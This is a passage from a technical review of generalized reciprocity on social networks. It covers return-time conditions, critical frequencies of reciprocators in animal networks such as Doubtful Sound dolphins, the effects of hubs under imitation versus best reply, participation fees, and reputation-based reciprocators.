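A wider spread in return times helps cooperation, because early returns raise the chance of being repaid before the game ends by more than late ones lower it. When w is 0.9, a favour that always returns on move 20 has a 14% chance of arriving in time. If it were equally likely to return on move 2 or move 38, the average would still be 20, but the chance would be 46%. A one-way ring has no spread, and no other network with equal degrees and the same number of agents needs a higher w to sustain cooperation.

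Triangles add only a modest number of early returns. In a network where everyone has six neighbours, recipients return one in six favours directly to the giver, whatever the clustering. The share that returns around a triangle, on the third move, is 5/36 times the clustering coefficient, or about 6% when the coefficient is 0.4.

The table shows the condition applied to networks of 200 agents with b = 3 and c = 1. In every row, each agent has an average return time of 200 steps. The return times for the three randomly wired networks come from Hormann and colleagues' approximation.

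| Network of 200 agents | Neighbours each | Clustering | w needed | Average length of game needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way ring | 1 to help | 0 | 0.994 | 182 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 199 | 1 | 0.990 | 100 |
| Random wiring | 6 | About 0.02 | 0.981 | 52 |
| Random wiring, each agent in three triangles | 6 | 0.2 | 0.974 | 39 |
| Random wiring, each agent in two groups of four | 6 | 0.4 | 0.951 | 20 |
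| Unrewired ring lattice | 6 | 0.6 | 0.848 | 7 |
| Two-way ring | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

Clustering does not reliably predict the required w when degrees differ between networks. The network with the most clustering requires one of the highest values, because a favour can go to any of 199 people. The two-way ring requires the lowest value even though it has no triangles, because half of all favours go straight back to the person who just helped. It requires a lower w than the one-way ring only because help can return along the link it came by, which is effectively direct reciprocity.

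Among the randomly wired networks, raising clustering from 0.02 to 0.4 lowers the required w by only 0.03, but it cuts the required length of the game from 52 steps to 20. That could matter a great deal to agents who expect to meet for about 30 steps. Differences in w can look smaller than they are when w is close to 1, and Masuda's comparisons also use w.

### The lattice where size does not matter

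The unrewired ring lattice was the only network in which the required w did not rise with population size. It has no shortcuts, so when everyone has six neighbours, a favour can move at most three places along the circle at each step. Tishby, Biham and Katzav (2021), in *Analytical results for the distribution of first return times of random walks*, recall George Pólya's proof that a random walker is certain to return to its starting point on an endless line or flat grid, but may never return in three or more dimensions. A long, thin lattice behaves like a line. Favours stay near the people who gave them, so adding agents on the far side of the circle does not change the required w.

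Moving just a few links ends this protection. The rewired lattice keeps most of its triangles, but a favour passed along a shortcut can end up anywhere in the population. High clustering therefore cannot explain why the unrewired lattice is protected. Masuda considers the unrewired lattice unrealistic because the average distance between two agents is so large, whereas people in real social networks are usually only a few links apart.

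### How large a population can be

Tishby and colleagues found that return times fall into two groups in a large random network where everyone has k neighbours. A share 1/(k − 1) of walkers return by retracing their own path. With six neighbours, this is one walker in five, and these walkers take 2.5 steps on average. The other four in five wander off and take about 250 steps to return in a network of 200.

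With b = 3 and c = 1, a favour needs at least a one-in-three chance of coming back. The chance of a quick return is at most one in five, so the game must last long enough for some of the favours that wander through the network to return too. These take longer to return in larger populations. Going from 200 agents to 2,000 raises the required w from 0.981 to about 0.998, so the game must last roughly ten times as long.

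If b/c is greater than k − 1, quick returns alone can be enough. Combining the return-time condition with Hormann and colleagues' formula for networks without loops gives a threshold that no longer depends on population size:

w > k(b/c) / ((b/c)² + k − 1).

In any large random network where each person has six neighbours, w must exceed 0.88 if b/c is 6 and 0.57 if b/c is 10. Masuda concludes that cooperation through generalized reciprocity is unlikely in large networks in general, but the calculations that varied population size used b/c = 3 and an average degree of 6. With fewer neighbours or larger benefits, full cooperation can survive one defector in a large population, though it does so through favours that go back along the links they came by, not through help that travels round the network.

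According to Hormann and colleagues, dividing the population into communities has little effect on return times in a large network, as long as the number of communities stays fixed while the network grows.

### Why agents with few links defect first

Full cooperation is stable only if no agent gains by defecting, so Masuda takes the highest w that any agent requires as the threshold for the whole network. In both scale-free networks, agents with fewer neighbours required a higher w. In the random regular network, where everyone had six neighbours, all agents required about the same w.

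Masuda explains that little help flows through an agent with few links, so when it defects, the rest of the network is hardly affected and the agent loses little in return. Kac's formula leads to the same conclusion. In Masuda's Barabási–Albert network of 200 agents, the average degree was 6, but the least connected agents had only three neighbours. A favour takes about 400 steps on average to return to one of them, twice as long as in a network where every agent has the same degree. Scale-free networks are therefore worse at sustaining cooperation than equal-degree networks with the same average degree, although hubs have the opposite effect in models of generalized reciprocity where agents imitate successful neighbours.

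In the network of eight people, which has nine links, the average return time is 18 steps for Gil and 3.6 for Chloe. With b = 3 and c = 1, Chloe has no reason to defect as long as w is above 0.46, but for Gil the threshold is 0.86.

An agent's position also depends on its neighbours' degrees, and it is weakest when the agent has few links and those links lead to hubs. Chloe returns only a fifth of what Gil gives her, whereas her neighbours, who have few others to help, return on average two thirds of her help at the next step.

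Masuda preferred this test to a model of imitation because agents with different degrees are, in effect, playing different games.

### What happens after the first defection

One defector makes defection more attractive to others. A favour that reaches a defector goes no further, so every remaining reciprocator is less likely to get its favours back. In all of Masuda's numerical results, once one agent had reason to defect, others followed until nobody cooperated. Masuda compares this to the way one overloaded line can black out a power grid.

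The return-time condition describes this process if it counts only favours that return before reaching a defector. For the same eight people, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.75, a favour must have at least a 33% chance of returning in time.

1. Gil's favours have a 23% chance, and so do Hana's. Both stop helping.
2. Chloe's chance falls from 61% to 31%, because two of her five neighbours now return nothing. She stops as well.
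3. Ana and Ben have only each other left. Half of what each gives still goes to Chloe, and their chance is 19%. They stop.
4. Dev's chance is 40%, and Eli's and Fay's is 45%. They still gain by passing help on.

The cascade ends with five defectors, so defection does not always spread to everyone. Dev, Eli and Fay form a triangle with only one link to the outside, which keeps most of their favours among themselves. But Dev cannot tell who gave nothing and still passes a third of any help received to Chloe. Reciprocators in this model start no new chains after the game begins, so the help circulating among the three shrinks at every step and eventually dies out.

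## Finding how many reciprocators are needed before the rule spreads

Masuda's test starts with everyone cooperating. In *The evolution of generalized reciprocity on social interaction networks*, van Doorn and Taborsky (2011) instead compared reciprocators with defectors at every mixture of the two. They found that each network has its own critical frequency, the share of reciprocators above which selection favours them.

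Each agent in the model occupies one position in a network and is either a reciprocator or a defector. A reciprocator starts one chain of help on average, and whenever it receives help it helps a randomly chosen neighbour. A chain therefore passes from one reciprocator to another and ends only when it reaches a defector.

At the end of each generation, agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, a few of which mutate to the other strategy. The offspring then take random positions in the network, so relatives don't settle next to one another. This rules out network reciprocity, which depends on local clusters of cooperators. Reciprocators can gain an advantage only from help that returns to them.

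### How much help has to come back

Let k be the average number of times a chain returns to a reciprocator that has already given help in it. (In earlier sections, k stood for the number of neighbours.) Suppose Ana and Ben are the only reciprocators in the network of eight people, and Ana starts a chain. Half the time she helps Ben, and half the time Ben then helps her, so the chain returns with probability 1/4. If it returns, Ana gives again, so it returns a second time with probability 1/16. Adding the probabilities of all possible returns gives k = 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3.

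In a chain that it starts, a reciprocator gives k + 1 times and receives k times, so it gains

kb − (k + 1)c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, Ana gains 1/3. If somebody else starts the chain and it reaches a reciprocator, the reciprocator receives help k + 1 times and passes it on each time, gaining (k + 1)(b − c). A defector in the same position would receive b once and end the chain. The reciprocator's lead is (k + 1)(b − c) − b, which is again kb − (k + 1)c. If chains reach both types equally often, reciprocators therefore earn more than defectors whenever

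c < b · k/(k + 1).

The fraction k/(k + 1), which Van Doorn and Taborsky call the yield of altruism, is the share of a reciprocator's favours that come back. Ana gives 4/3 favours on average and receives 1/3, so her yield is 1/4. The condition has the same form as the return-time condition for a single defector, except that a favour is now lost if it reaches a defector before it returns, rather than if the game ends.

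A lone reciprocator has a yield of 0, because nobody passes its help on. As the share of reciprocators rises, chains travel further before reaching a defector and have more chances to return. If there are no defectors, chains never end and the yield is 1. Since the yield rises steadily from 0 to 1, it equals c/b at exactly one share of reciprocators, which is the critical frequency.

### From the network to the critical frequency

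When reciprocators are rare, help usually comes straight back or not at all. Let x be the share of reciprocators. A recipient is a reciprocator with probability x and, if it has d neighbours, picks the original giver with probability 1/d. The yield is therefore approximately

x/d,

where d is the mean degree of the network. If 10% of agents are reciprocators and everyone has five neighbours, about 2% of help comes back. This approximation breaks down as reciprocators become common, because help can then also return by longer routes.

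Van Doorn and Taborsky include the longer routes by using the normalized Laplacian, a table with one row and one column for each agent. *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph*, the first chapter of Chung's *Spectral Graph Theory*, defines its entries as 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(d₁d₂) for two linked agents with degrees d₁ and d₂, and 0 for two unlinked agents.

The eigenvalues of this table describe how the network is divided. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of numbers, one per agent, for which replacing every agent's number with the average of its neighbours' numbers multiplies them all by 1 − λ. For example, suppose 64 agents form two halves, and each agent has 15 neighbours in its own half and one in the other. If everyone in one half has +1 and everyone in the other has −1, the neighbours of an agent with +1 average (15 − 1)/16 = 0.875, so λ is 0.125. If each agent instead had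 one neighbour in its own half and 15 in the other, the factor would be −0.875 and λ would be 1.875. Eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, with low values reflecting separate communities and high values reflecting groups whose links run mostly between them.

A network of N agents has N eigenvalues, and the formula for k adds up a term for each:

k = (1/N) · Σ (1 − λ) / (1 − x(1 − λ)).

The formula works because the average of (1 − λ)ᵗ over all the eigenvalues is the probability that a random walk is back at its starting point after t moves. A chain makes t moves only if the first t − 1 recipients all pass help on, and the formula assumes this has probability xᵗ⁻¹. Multiplying the two probabilities for each t and adding up the results gives the expected number of returns.

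On a two-way ring, the factors 1 − λ are the cosines of N equally spaced angles. For a long ring, the sum simplifies to

k = (1/x) · (1/√(1 − x²) − 1).

With b/c = 5, reciprocators need k to be at least 1/4, so that one fifth of their help comes back. According to the formula, k reaches 1/4 at x = 0.43.

### An exact check on the ring

This figure is too high because a chain on a ring keeps moving back and forth over the same few agents. The formula treats every visit as a new chance of meeting a defector, even when the agent has already passed help on. In their supporting information, van Doorn and Taborsky show that the formula gives a lower bound on k, and they list the ring among the networks where the true value may be well above it. Counting the returns exactly lowers the critical frequency to 0.27.

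The condition on k is also an approximation because it treats the number of chains that reach an agent as unrelated to the number of times each chain returns. On a ring, both numbers are higher for a reciprocator in the middle of a long row of reciprocators.

Comparing payoffs directly avoids both problems. The calculation is not in the paper, but it requires only the average number of acts in a chain, L. Each reciprocator starts one chain, so reciprocators give L times on average. The last act in every chain goes to a defector, so they receive L − 1 times. Defectors receive x/(1 − x) times each, because that is the number of chains per defector. Reciprocators earn more if

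L > [b/(b − c)] · [1/(1 − x)].

In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, the average chain has 1/(1 − x) acts. For the rule to spread when b/c = 5, chains on a network must be at least 25% longer than this. On a long ring, the average chain length L is 1/(1 − x)², so the condition becomes x > c/b, or x > 0.2. At x = 0.2, the average chain has 1.56 acts. A reciprocator receives 0.56 acts on average and gives 1.56, while a defector receives 0.25 and gives none, so both have a payoff of 1.25.

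### Sixty-two dolphins

Van Doorn and Taborsky's main example is a network of bottlenose dolphins in Doubtful Sound, a fjord in New Zealand. Lusseau (2003), in *The emergent properties of a dolphin social network*, photographed the members of 1,292 schools over seven years and linked two dolphins if they appeared together more often than chance would predict. The version van Doorn and Taborsky use has 62 dolphins and 159 links, about five links per dolphin. Lusseau and Newman (2004), in *Identifying the role that individual animals play in their social network*, found two communities joined by a few "brokers" with links to both. When the most important broker disappeared for a time, the population split along the boundary between the two communities.

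The table compares the dolphins' critical frequencies with those for a long ring.

| b/c | Long ring, from the eigenvalue formula | Long ring, from exact payoffs | Dolphin network | Reciprocators needed among 62 dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.44 | About 27 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.71 | About 44 |
| 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.92 | About 57 |

The dolphin figures come from simulated counts of returns, which allow for repeated visits to the same agents but still rely on the approximate condition on k.

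Even with b/c = 5, selection opposes reciprocators until they make up 71% of the population. They can reach that share only by chance, through mutation, migration or random differences in who leaves offspring. Van Doorn and Taborsky simulated this process with b = 0.025, c = 0.005 and one mutation per 10,000 births. The population nearly always consisted almost entirely of one type, and occasionally switched rapidly to the other. Populations of defectors switched to reciprocators at a rate of 8.77 per 100,000 generations, and populations of reciprocators switched back at a rate of 2.68. Over the long run, reciprocators averaged 75% of the population.

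The rates differ because selection is weak when reciprocators are rare and strong when they are common. A lone reciprocator starts a chain that ends at once, which lowers its fitness by 0.005 from a baseline of 1. When there is only one defector, the average chain would have about 155 acts, based on the network measures in the supporting information. The typical reciprocator would then have a fitness of about 4.1 and the defector about 2.5.

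Selection did not help reciprocators take over, despite the 75%. If payoffs had no effect, each type would replace the other at the mutation rate, or 10 times per 100,000 generations. Reciprocators took over slightly less often than that, and defectors much less often. The result therefore depends on the population and payoffs being small enough for chance to have a large effect. With many more dolphins or a higher cost of helping, reciprocators would rarely drift past 71%.

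Rare reciprocators are at a disadvantage because they start chains of help, and in the model only they do so. Van Doorn and Taborsky note that selection need not oppose them if defectors were just as likely to help spontaneously, or if spontaneous help were rare. Voelkl (2015), in *The evolution of generalized reciprocity in social interaction networks*, treated starting help and reciprocating it as separately inherited traits. Cooperation was then likely to evolve on certain sparse networks if strategies were all-or-nothing.

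### Sparse links help reciprocators get started

Van Doorn and Taborsky built artificial networks of 128 agents to separate the effects of different network features. Every agent in a given network had the same number of neighbors, so there were no hubs.

In the first set, agents had two, four or eight neighbours. The critical frequency rose steeply with the number of neighbours. For b/c = 5 and randomly placed links, the eigenvalue formula gives roughly 0.7 with four neighbours and 0.9 with eight, compared with 0.43 on the ring. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to return help to the one who gave it, and chains of help soon leave the area where they started. Dubey and Chakraborty, whose simulations also include reputation-based reciprocators, likewise found that generalized reciprocity did best when agents had few neighbours.

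### Communities protect reciprocators once they are common

In the second set, every agent had six neighbours. Van Doorn and Taborsky started with dense clusters of 16 agents and replaced some of the links inside clusters with links between them. The most strongly divided network had the lowest critical frequency, but most of the improvement in yield appeared when most agents were already reciprocators.

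Communities do little for rare reciprocators. They make help more likely to return through other members of the group, but this requires at least two reciprocators in a row. They do not change the chance of a direct return, which depends on degree. Suppose each agent has six neighbours and a clustering coefficient of 0.4. When 10% of agents are reciprocators, a gift returns directly with probability 1.7% and around a triangle with probability 0.06%. When 90% are reciprocators, the figures are 15% and 4.5%. The chance of return by a longer route rises by an even larger factor, since every additional agent on the route must also be a reciprocator.

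Communities also keep most reciprocators away from any one defector. In a network of two communities, a defector takes help from its own community but receives little from the other. The defector's neighbours then have less help to pass on, so it can expect less in future.

The relevant measure is the mean access time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to reach a randomly chosen agent. Van Doorn and Taborsky divide it by the value for a network in which everyone is linked to everyone. When defectors are few, this ratio is how many times longer chains last than in the fully linked network. By the chain-length condition above, reciprocators then stay ahead if the ratio is above b/(b − c), which is 1.25 for b/c = 5.

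This result is compatible with Masuda's finding that triangles do little for cooperation in large networks, because Masuda's model penalizes late returns. Here, a favour can take any amount of time to return as long as it avoids defectors. Communities therefore help more when defectors are the main threat to a chain of favours than when favours must return quickly.

### Long-distance links and two-sided networks help defectors

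The third set of networks had seven links per agent, but the arrangement of links within and between clusters of 16 varied. Having few links between clusters raised the yield more than dividing each cluster into smaller groups did. A long-distance link lets a chain leave the cluster where it started and pass through several distant ones before it returns, so many more defectors could end it.

A network is bipartite if its agents form two groups and every link joins one group to the other. Help therefore always crosses to the other group and can never return around a triangle. In an almost bipartite network of 64 agents, van Doorn and Taborsky found that a single defector could exploit the whole population, reducing what reciprocators received everywhere in the network. In the eigenvalue formula, a bipartite division has a λ above 1 and lowers k, while a division into separate communities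 has a λ below 1 and raises k.

### Nineteen animal networks

Van Doorn and Taborsky also calculated critical frequencies for 19 networks from 12 vertebrate species. The table gives their results for b/c = 5. The chance of direct return is the probability that help comes straight back if everyone reciprocates.

| Network | Animals | Chance of direct return | Mean access time (1 if all are linked) | Critical frequency |
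|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamadryas baboons, grooming | 35 | 0.28 | 5.53 | 0.39 |
| African cichlids, three networks | 72 each | 0.20–0.25 | 3.28–3.76 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Yellow-bellied marmots, three networks | 35–45 | 0.19–0.23 | 4.07–8.13 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Leaf-roosting bats | 55 | 0.21 | 4.29 | 0.48 |
| Bottlenose dolphins, companions | 62 | 0.19 | 2.54 | 0.72 |
| Vervet monkeys, grooming | 31 | 0.07 | 13.4 | 0.80 |
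| Guinea baboons | 33 | 0.08 | 6.56 | 0.83 |
| Trinidadian guppies, shoals | 99 | 0.09 | 2.72 | 0.87 |
| Collared mangabeys, grooming | 35 | 0.04 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Bechstein's bats, roosting | 42 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Bottlenose dolphins, schools | 120 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Galápagos sea lions | 405 | 0.06 | 3.00 | 0.97 |
| House finches, three networks | 528–835 | 0.03–0.05 | 1.81–2.17 | 0.98–0.99 |

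The networks differ far more in how easily reciprocators could take hold than in how well they could resist defectors afterwards. In most of them, the mean access time is higher than in random networks with a similar number of links, often because the networks contain communities. In the vervets and Guinea baboons, a few individuals form a dense core with others attached around it.

The mangabeys, the Bechstein's bats and the dolphin schools are exceptions. The bats form two clear communities, but the one bat that connects them has more links than any other, so chains cross easily. All three networks behave almost like populations in which anyone can meet anyone, where defectors always earn more, so the critical frequencies of 0.89 to 0.96 are misleading. The condition on k assumes that chains reach both types equally often, but a chain must avoid every defector to reach a given reciprocator,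 and only the other defectors to reach a given defector. This makes a large difference when few defectors are left. With mean access times below 1.25, reciprocators in these networks would probably earn less than a defector even if only one were left.

The networks record which animals were seen together or interacted, not which helped each other. The results also depend on how researchers define a link. Researchers built the two dolphin networks from similar photographic surveys but used different methods, and the critical frequencies are 0.72 and 0.96. Van Doorn and Taborsky point out that long-term records make animals appear to have more partners than they have at any one time. Networks of current partners would be sparser and more divided, and so more favourable to reciprocators.

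## Judging the effect of highly connected agents

In Masuda's best-reply analysis, hubs make full cooperation harder to sustain. But in *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks*, Akio Iwagami and Naoki Masuda found that when agents imitate successful neighbours, hubs let generalized reciprocity take over at benefits far too low for it to do so on most other networks. The two results are compatible because they assume different rules for how agents decide whether to keep helping.

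### Five networks of imitators

Iwagami and Masuda placed 10,000 agents on each of five networks. In the scale-free (Barabási–Albert) network, agents had eight neighbours on average and at least four. Every agent had exactly eight neighbours in three other networks: a random regular network, a square grid, and a ring where each agent was connected to the four nearest on either side. The fifth network was a ring where each agent had one neighbour on either side.

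Half the agents began as generous cooperators with p = 0.8, and the rest as defectors. After each round, 200 randomly chosen agents each copied their highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour's total payoff was higher than their own. The cost c was 1. On every network except the random regular one, the population jumped from all defectors to all generous cooperators once the benefit b passed a threshold. Peña and colleagues later repeated the simulations on four of the networks and estimated the thresholds by interpolating between the values of b they tried.

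| Network | Neighbours | Threshold for b/c, Iwagami and Masuda | Threshold for b/c, Peña and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 8 on average | Lowest of the five | 1.17 |
| Ring | 2 | About 2.6 | 2.95 |
| Ring | 8 | Third lowest | 4.01 |
| Square grid | 8 | Fourth lowest | Not simulated |
| Random regular | 8 | Above 10 | Above 10 |

The results were similar with average degrees of 6 and 14, and with passing probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9. When Iwagami and Masuda made copying partly random, the threshold on the ring became about as low as on the scale-free network, or lower. The threshold on the scale-free network was still much lower than on the random regular network.

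Iwagami and Masuda also ran simulations that began with equal shares of generous cooperators, defectors, passers-on and classical cooperators, who start chains but never pass help on. On the scale-free network, defectors and passers-on died out at every benefit tested. Most runs ended with only generous cooperators or only classical cooperators, and generous cooperators won more often as the benefit rose. Because classical cooperators sometimes won, hubs can also spread help that involves no reciprocity.

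### How a reciprocating hub takes over its neighbourhood

Iwagami and Masuda used b = 1.5 in one of their runs. The rough payoff calculation here is not from their paper, and it assumes that agents receive help in proportion to their number of neighbours. At the start, the average agent receives 0.83 acts of help per round, or about 0.1 for each of its eight links.

| Agent | Acts received | Acts given | Payoff |
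|---|---|---|---|
| Generous cooperator with 4 neighbours | 0.4 | 1.32 | −0.72 |
| Defector with 4 neighbours | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Generous cooperator with 100 neighbours | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Defector with 100 neighbours | 10 | 0 | 15 |

Defectors earn more than generous cooperators with the same number of neighbours. Generous cooperators nevertheless take over, in four steps:

1. Chains of help reach hubs more often than other agents, because more neighbours can choose them. Hubs therefore have the highest payoffs, whichever strategy they follow.
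2. If a hub defects, its neighbours copy it and stop helping. The hub then receives less and less, until a reciprocating neighbour earns more and the hub copies that neighbour.
3. If a hub reciprocates, its neighbours copy it and start helping, and some of that help goes to the hub. In a network of only generous cooperators, the hub with 100 neighbours would earn about 43.
4. A defector next to such a hub has too few neighbours of its own to earn as much. The hub doesn't copy the defector, and the hub's other neighbours go on copying the hub.

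In the run with b = 1.5, generous cooperators held most of the hubs by round 200 and the whole network by round 2,400. The same process cannot start on a random regular network, because every agent there has the same number of neighbours. With the payoffs above, a generous cooperator needs at least 23 neighbours to earn more than a defector with four.

Defectors died out in this run even though they earned more on average than generous cooperators throughout. Any of an agent's neighbours might copy it, so agents with more neighbours have more potential imitators. Suppose there are 20 generous cooperators, one hub with 100 neighbours and 19 agents with four, and every defector has four. The generous cooperators earn −0.38 on average and the defectors 0.60. If each agent's payoff is counted once for every neighbour, the generous cooperators' average rises to 3.1 and the defectors' stays at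 0.60. Iwagami and Masuda conclude that this weighted average, rather than the ordinary one, determines which strategy spreads.

The simulations start with half the population reciprocating, so a typical hub has many reciprocating neighbours from the first round. A lone generous cooperator among defectors would earn −1 even on the largest hub, because every chain of help it started would end at once. The simulations therefore don't show that a few reciprocators could take over a network of defectors.

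Iwagami and Masuda add that the relationship between degree and payoff is only approximate. Chains may visit some less connected agents more often than hubs if the chains end early or if help can travel along a link in only one direction.

### Why agents who calculate do the opposite

Gil and Chloe, from the network of eight people, would behave differently under the two assumptions. Suppose everyone reciprocates, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.75. In Masuda's model, Chloe, who has five neighbours, earns 4.44 per step. Gil, whose only neighbour is Chloe, earns 0.89.

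If Gil stops helping, he earns 1.33 at that step and Chloe's payoff falls to 3.11. If he decided by imitation, he would see that Chloe still earned more than he did, copy her and start helping again. But if he calculated his own payoff, he would ignore Chloe's and do better by stopping, because his favours have only a 23% chance of returning in time, as in the earlier cascade.

A large gap in degree makes the hub look more worth copying to agents that imitate their neighbours. It also leaves the less connected agent with less to lose by defecting, which matters when agents calculate whether they would gain by no longer helping.

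The two analyses also start from different populations. Masuda starts with everyone reciprocating, so imitators there would have no defector to copy. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) point out in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* that agents who choose a best reply, unlike imitators, can bring back a strategy that nobody uses any more.

Hubs harm cooperation among calculating agents only if those agents look ahead. Roca and colleagues studied agents who chose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves and ignored the future. The agents played simple two-person games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, on lattices, random networks and two kinds of scale-free network. When half the agents cooperated at the start, the type of network made almost no difference to the outcome. An agent who chose moves this way would never help in the donation game, whether or not it was a hub.

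Other network features can also have opposite effects depending on whether agents imitate others or choose short-sighted best replies. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) simulated a game in which agents could cooperate, defect or do a job alone at a fixed cost. Having few neighbours often hindered cooperation when agents chose short-sighted best replies. An earlier study of the same game had found that networks helped cooperators survive when agents imitated others.

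### What an agent gains by copying a hub

A defector with four neighbours might see a generous cooperator with 100 neighbours earning 6. In the example with b = 1.5, copying this hub would change the defector's payoff from 0.60 to −0.72, because it would start giving as the hub does but still have only four neighbours. Its payoff might recover later if enough others switched too, but a defector in the same position would still earn more.

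Iwagami and Masuda call their use of total payoffs a major limitation. They suggest total payoffs may suit agents who don't know how many contacts their neighbours have. An agent who did know might divide each neighbour's payoff by that neighbour's number of links. The hub would then score 0.06 and the defector 0.15. If help reaches every link equally often, no generous cooperator can match a defector on this measure, however many neighbours it has.

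This supports the expectation, shared by Iwagami and Masuda and by Peña and colleagues, that averaging over links would hamper generalized reciprocity on networks with hubs. Neither group simulated it, but they cite studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which scale-free networks no longer promoted cooperation once agents compared average payoffs.

Averaging over links should leave the thresholds on the two rings unchanged, because everyone on a ring has the same number of neighbours and dividing by that number does not change who earns more. This averaging removes the advantage of hubs but keeps that of clusters. Averaging over interactions removes both advantages, since defectors then always win.

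### Paying for each act or for each contact

Peña and colleagues tested whether hubs still help once agents pay the participation fee d for each act of help. If h is a network's threshold without the fee, and c is 1, the new threshold for b is approximately

d + (1 + d)h.

The table applies this formula to their three estimates. The last column gives the smallest b at which an agent gains from receiving help and passing it on.

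| Fee per act (d) | Scale-free | Ring, 2 neighbours | Ring, 8 neighbours | Minimum on any network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 2.95 | 4.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.26 | 4.93 | 6.52 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.34 | 6.90 | 9.02 | 3 |

The fee raises every threshold, but the threshold on the scale-free network stays close to the minimum. Many acts pass through hubs, so even a small gain per act adds up to a large total. In the simulations with all four strategies, a fee of 1 let defectors win on the scale-free network, but only at very low benefits.

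An earlier study of unconditional cooperators and defectors reached the opposite conclusion about fees. Masuda's *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (2007) simulated 5,000 agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma with all their neighbours in each round. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector who met a cooperator earned T, and all other payoffs were 0. Every agent also paid a fee for each game. Once the fee reached 0.24, agents with more neighbours earned less, and hubs no longer guided the others' behaviour. With a fee of 0.3, the scale-free network had more cooperators than a random regular one only if T was 1.4 or lower, and with a fee of 1 it no longer had an advantage.

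In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, a hub incurs a fee on all its links in every round, including those to defectors who give it nothing. In Peña and colleagues' model, the fee applies only when one agent helps another.

Generalized reciprocity may therefore be just as vulnerable if links are costly to maintain. In the example with b = 1.5, each additional link adds only 0.07 per round to a generous cooperator's payoff at the start. If maintaining a link cost 0.1 per round, the generous cooperator with 100 neighbours would earn −4 and the defector with four would earn 0.2, so nobody would copy the hub. Anyone applying the scale-free result to a real population needs to know the cost of maintaining a contact as well as the cost of helping.

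### Which analysis fits a given population

People do sometimes imitate, at least when they can see what others earn. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 50 rounds, each with four fixed neighbours. Some saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the others saw only the choices. Those who saw earnings tended to copy neighbours who had earned more, especially when the difference was large. Cooperation still fell from about 50% to about 30% in the first ten rounds in both groups.

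In other experiments, people seemed to ignore their neighbours' earnings. *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) found that people were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just done so, and that the network had little influence on cooperation. A related modelling study, *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), replaced imitation with the behaviour people had shown in experiments. Cooperation then reached the same level on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

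Hubs can still matter when people don't imitate. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025), people offered to split a sum with neighbours, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. More than 90% of the people making offers chose close to the best reply to their neighbours' last decisions. Offers were fairest, averaging 47.9 out of 100, when the neighbours who insisted most on fairness held the best-connected positions. However, those neighbours could punish a low offer by rejecting it, while reciprocators have no such way to single out a defector.

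None of these experiments used chains of help, but they suggest that the choice of analysis should depend on what agents can observe and how they respond to it.

| How agents decide | Likely effect of hubs on generalized reciprocity | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| They copy the neighbour with the highest total payoff | Helpful | How many hubs and their neighbours reciprocate at the start, and what a link costs |
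| They copy the neighbour with the highest payoff per link | Little or none | Whether reciprocators form clusters |
| They weigh the future returns from their own help | Harmful | The return-time condition for the agents it favours least, usually those with few links |
| They consider only the immediate gain | None, because nobody helps | Whether anything else rewards helping at once |
| They respond to what their neighbours do, whatever it earns | Probably small | How often agents help after receiving help |

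If nobody knows how the agents decide, hiding neighbours' earnings from some of them, as Grujić and Lenaerts did, will show whether they use that information. Another test is to watch the agents with few links who are next to a reciprocating hub. Imitators will keep helping as long as the hub prospers, while agents who calculate their future returns will be among the first to stop.

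## Adding reputation, selective contact or small groups

Generalized reciprocity usually needs another mechanism, such as direct returns or clusters of neighbouring cooperators, to bring help back to those who give it. Researchers have also added reputations, which change who receives help; selective contact, which changes who meets whom; and small groups, which change how soon help returns. If one of these additions makes reciprocators more common, reciprocity itself may still contribute nothing, because unconditional helpers might have done just as well in their place.

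### Sharing a population with agents that check reputations

Dubey and Chakraborty mixed reciprocators and defectors with reputation-based reciprocators. Each agent in their model follows a single rule, whereas agents in Pal and colleagues' model learn how much weight to give each form of reciprocity.

In Dubey and Chakraborty's model, a reciprocator becomes grateful when it receives help and ungrateful when it is refused, and it helps only while it is grateful. Every agent also has a public image, which is good if the agent helped the last time it had the chance and bad if it refused. Reputation-based reciprocators help anyone with a good image. When they refuse a defector, their own image turns bad, because the model does not distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one.

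In the version for a very large population, h is the share of reciprocators who are grateful, g is the share of reciprocators with a good image, and m is the share of reputation-based reciprocators with a good image. Defectors always have a bad image. The table shows what the agent in each row earns on average from meeting the agent in each column.

| | Reciprocator | Reputation-based reciprocator | Defector |
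|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | h(b − c) | gb − hc | −hc |
| Reputation-based reciprocator | hb − gc | m(b − c) | 0 |
| Defector | hb | 0 | 0 |

Reciprocators and defectors still receive the same help from reciprocators. But only reciprocators receive any from the reputation-based agents, and this can cover the cost of their own giving. If y is the share of reputation-based agents in the population, reciprocators earn more than defectors when

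y > (c/b) · (h/g).

If h and g are equal, the share of reputation-based agents must exceed c/b. This threshold is 10% with Dubey and Chakraborty's values of b = 1 and c = 0.1, and a third with b = 3 and c = 1.

All three types earn the same when y equals this threshold and the share of reciprocators is

h(b − c)m / (bg²).

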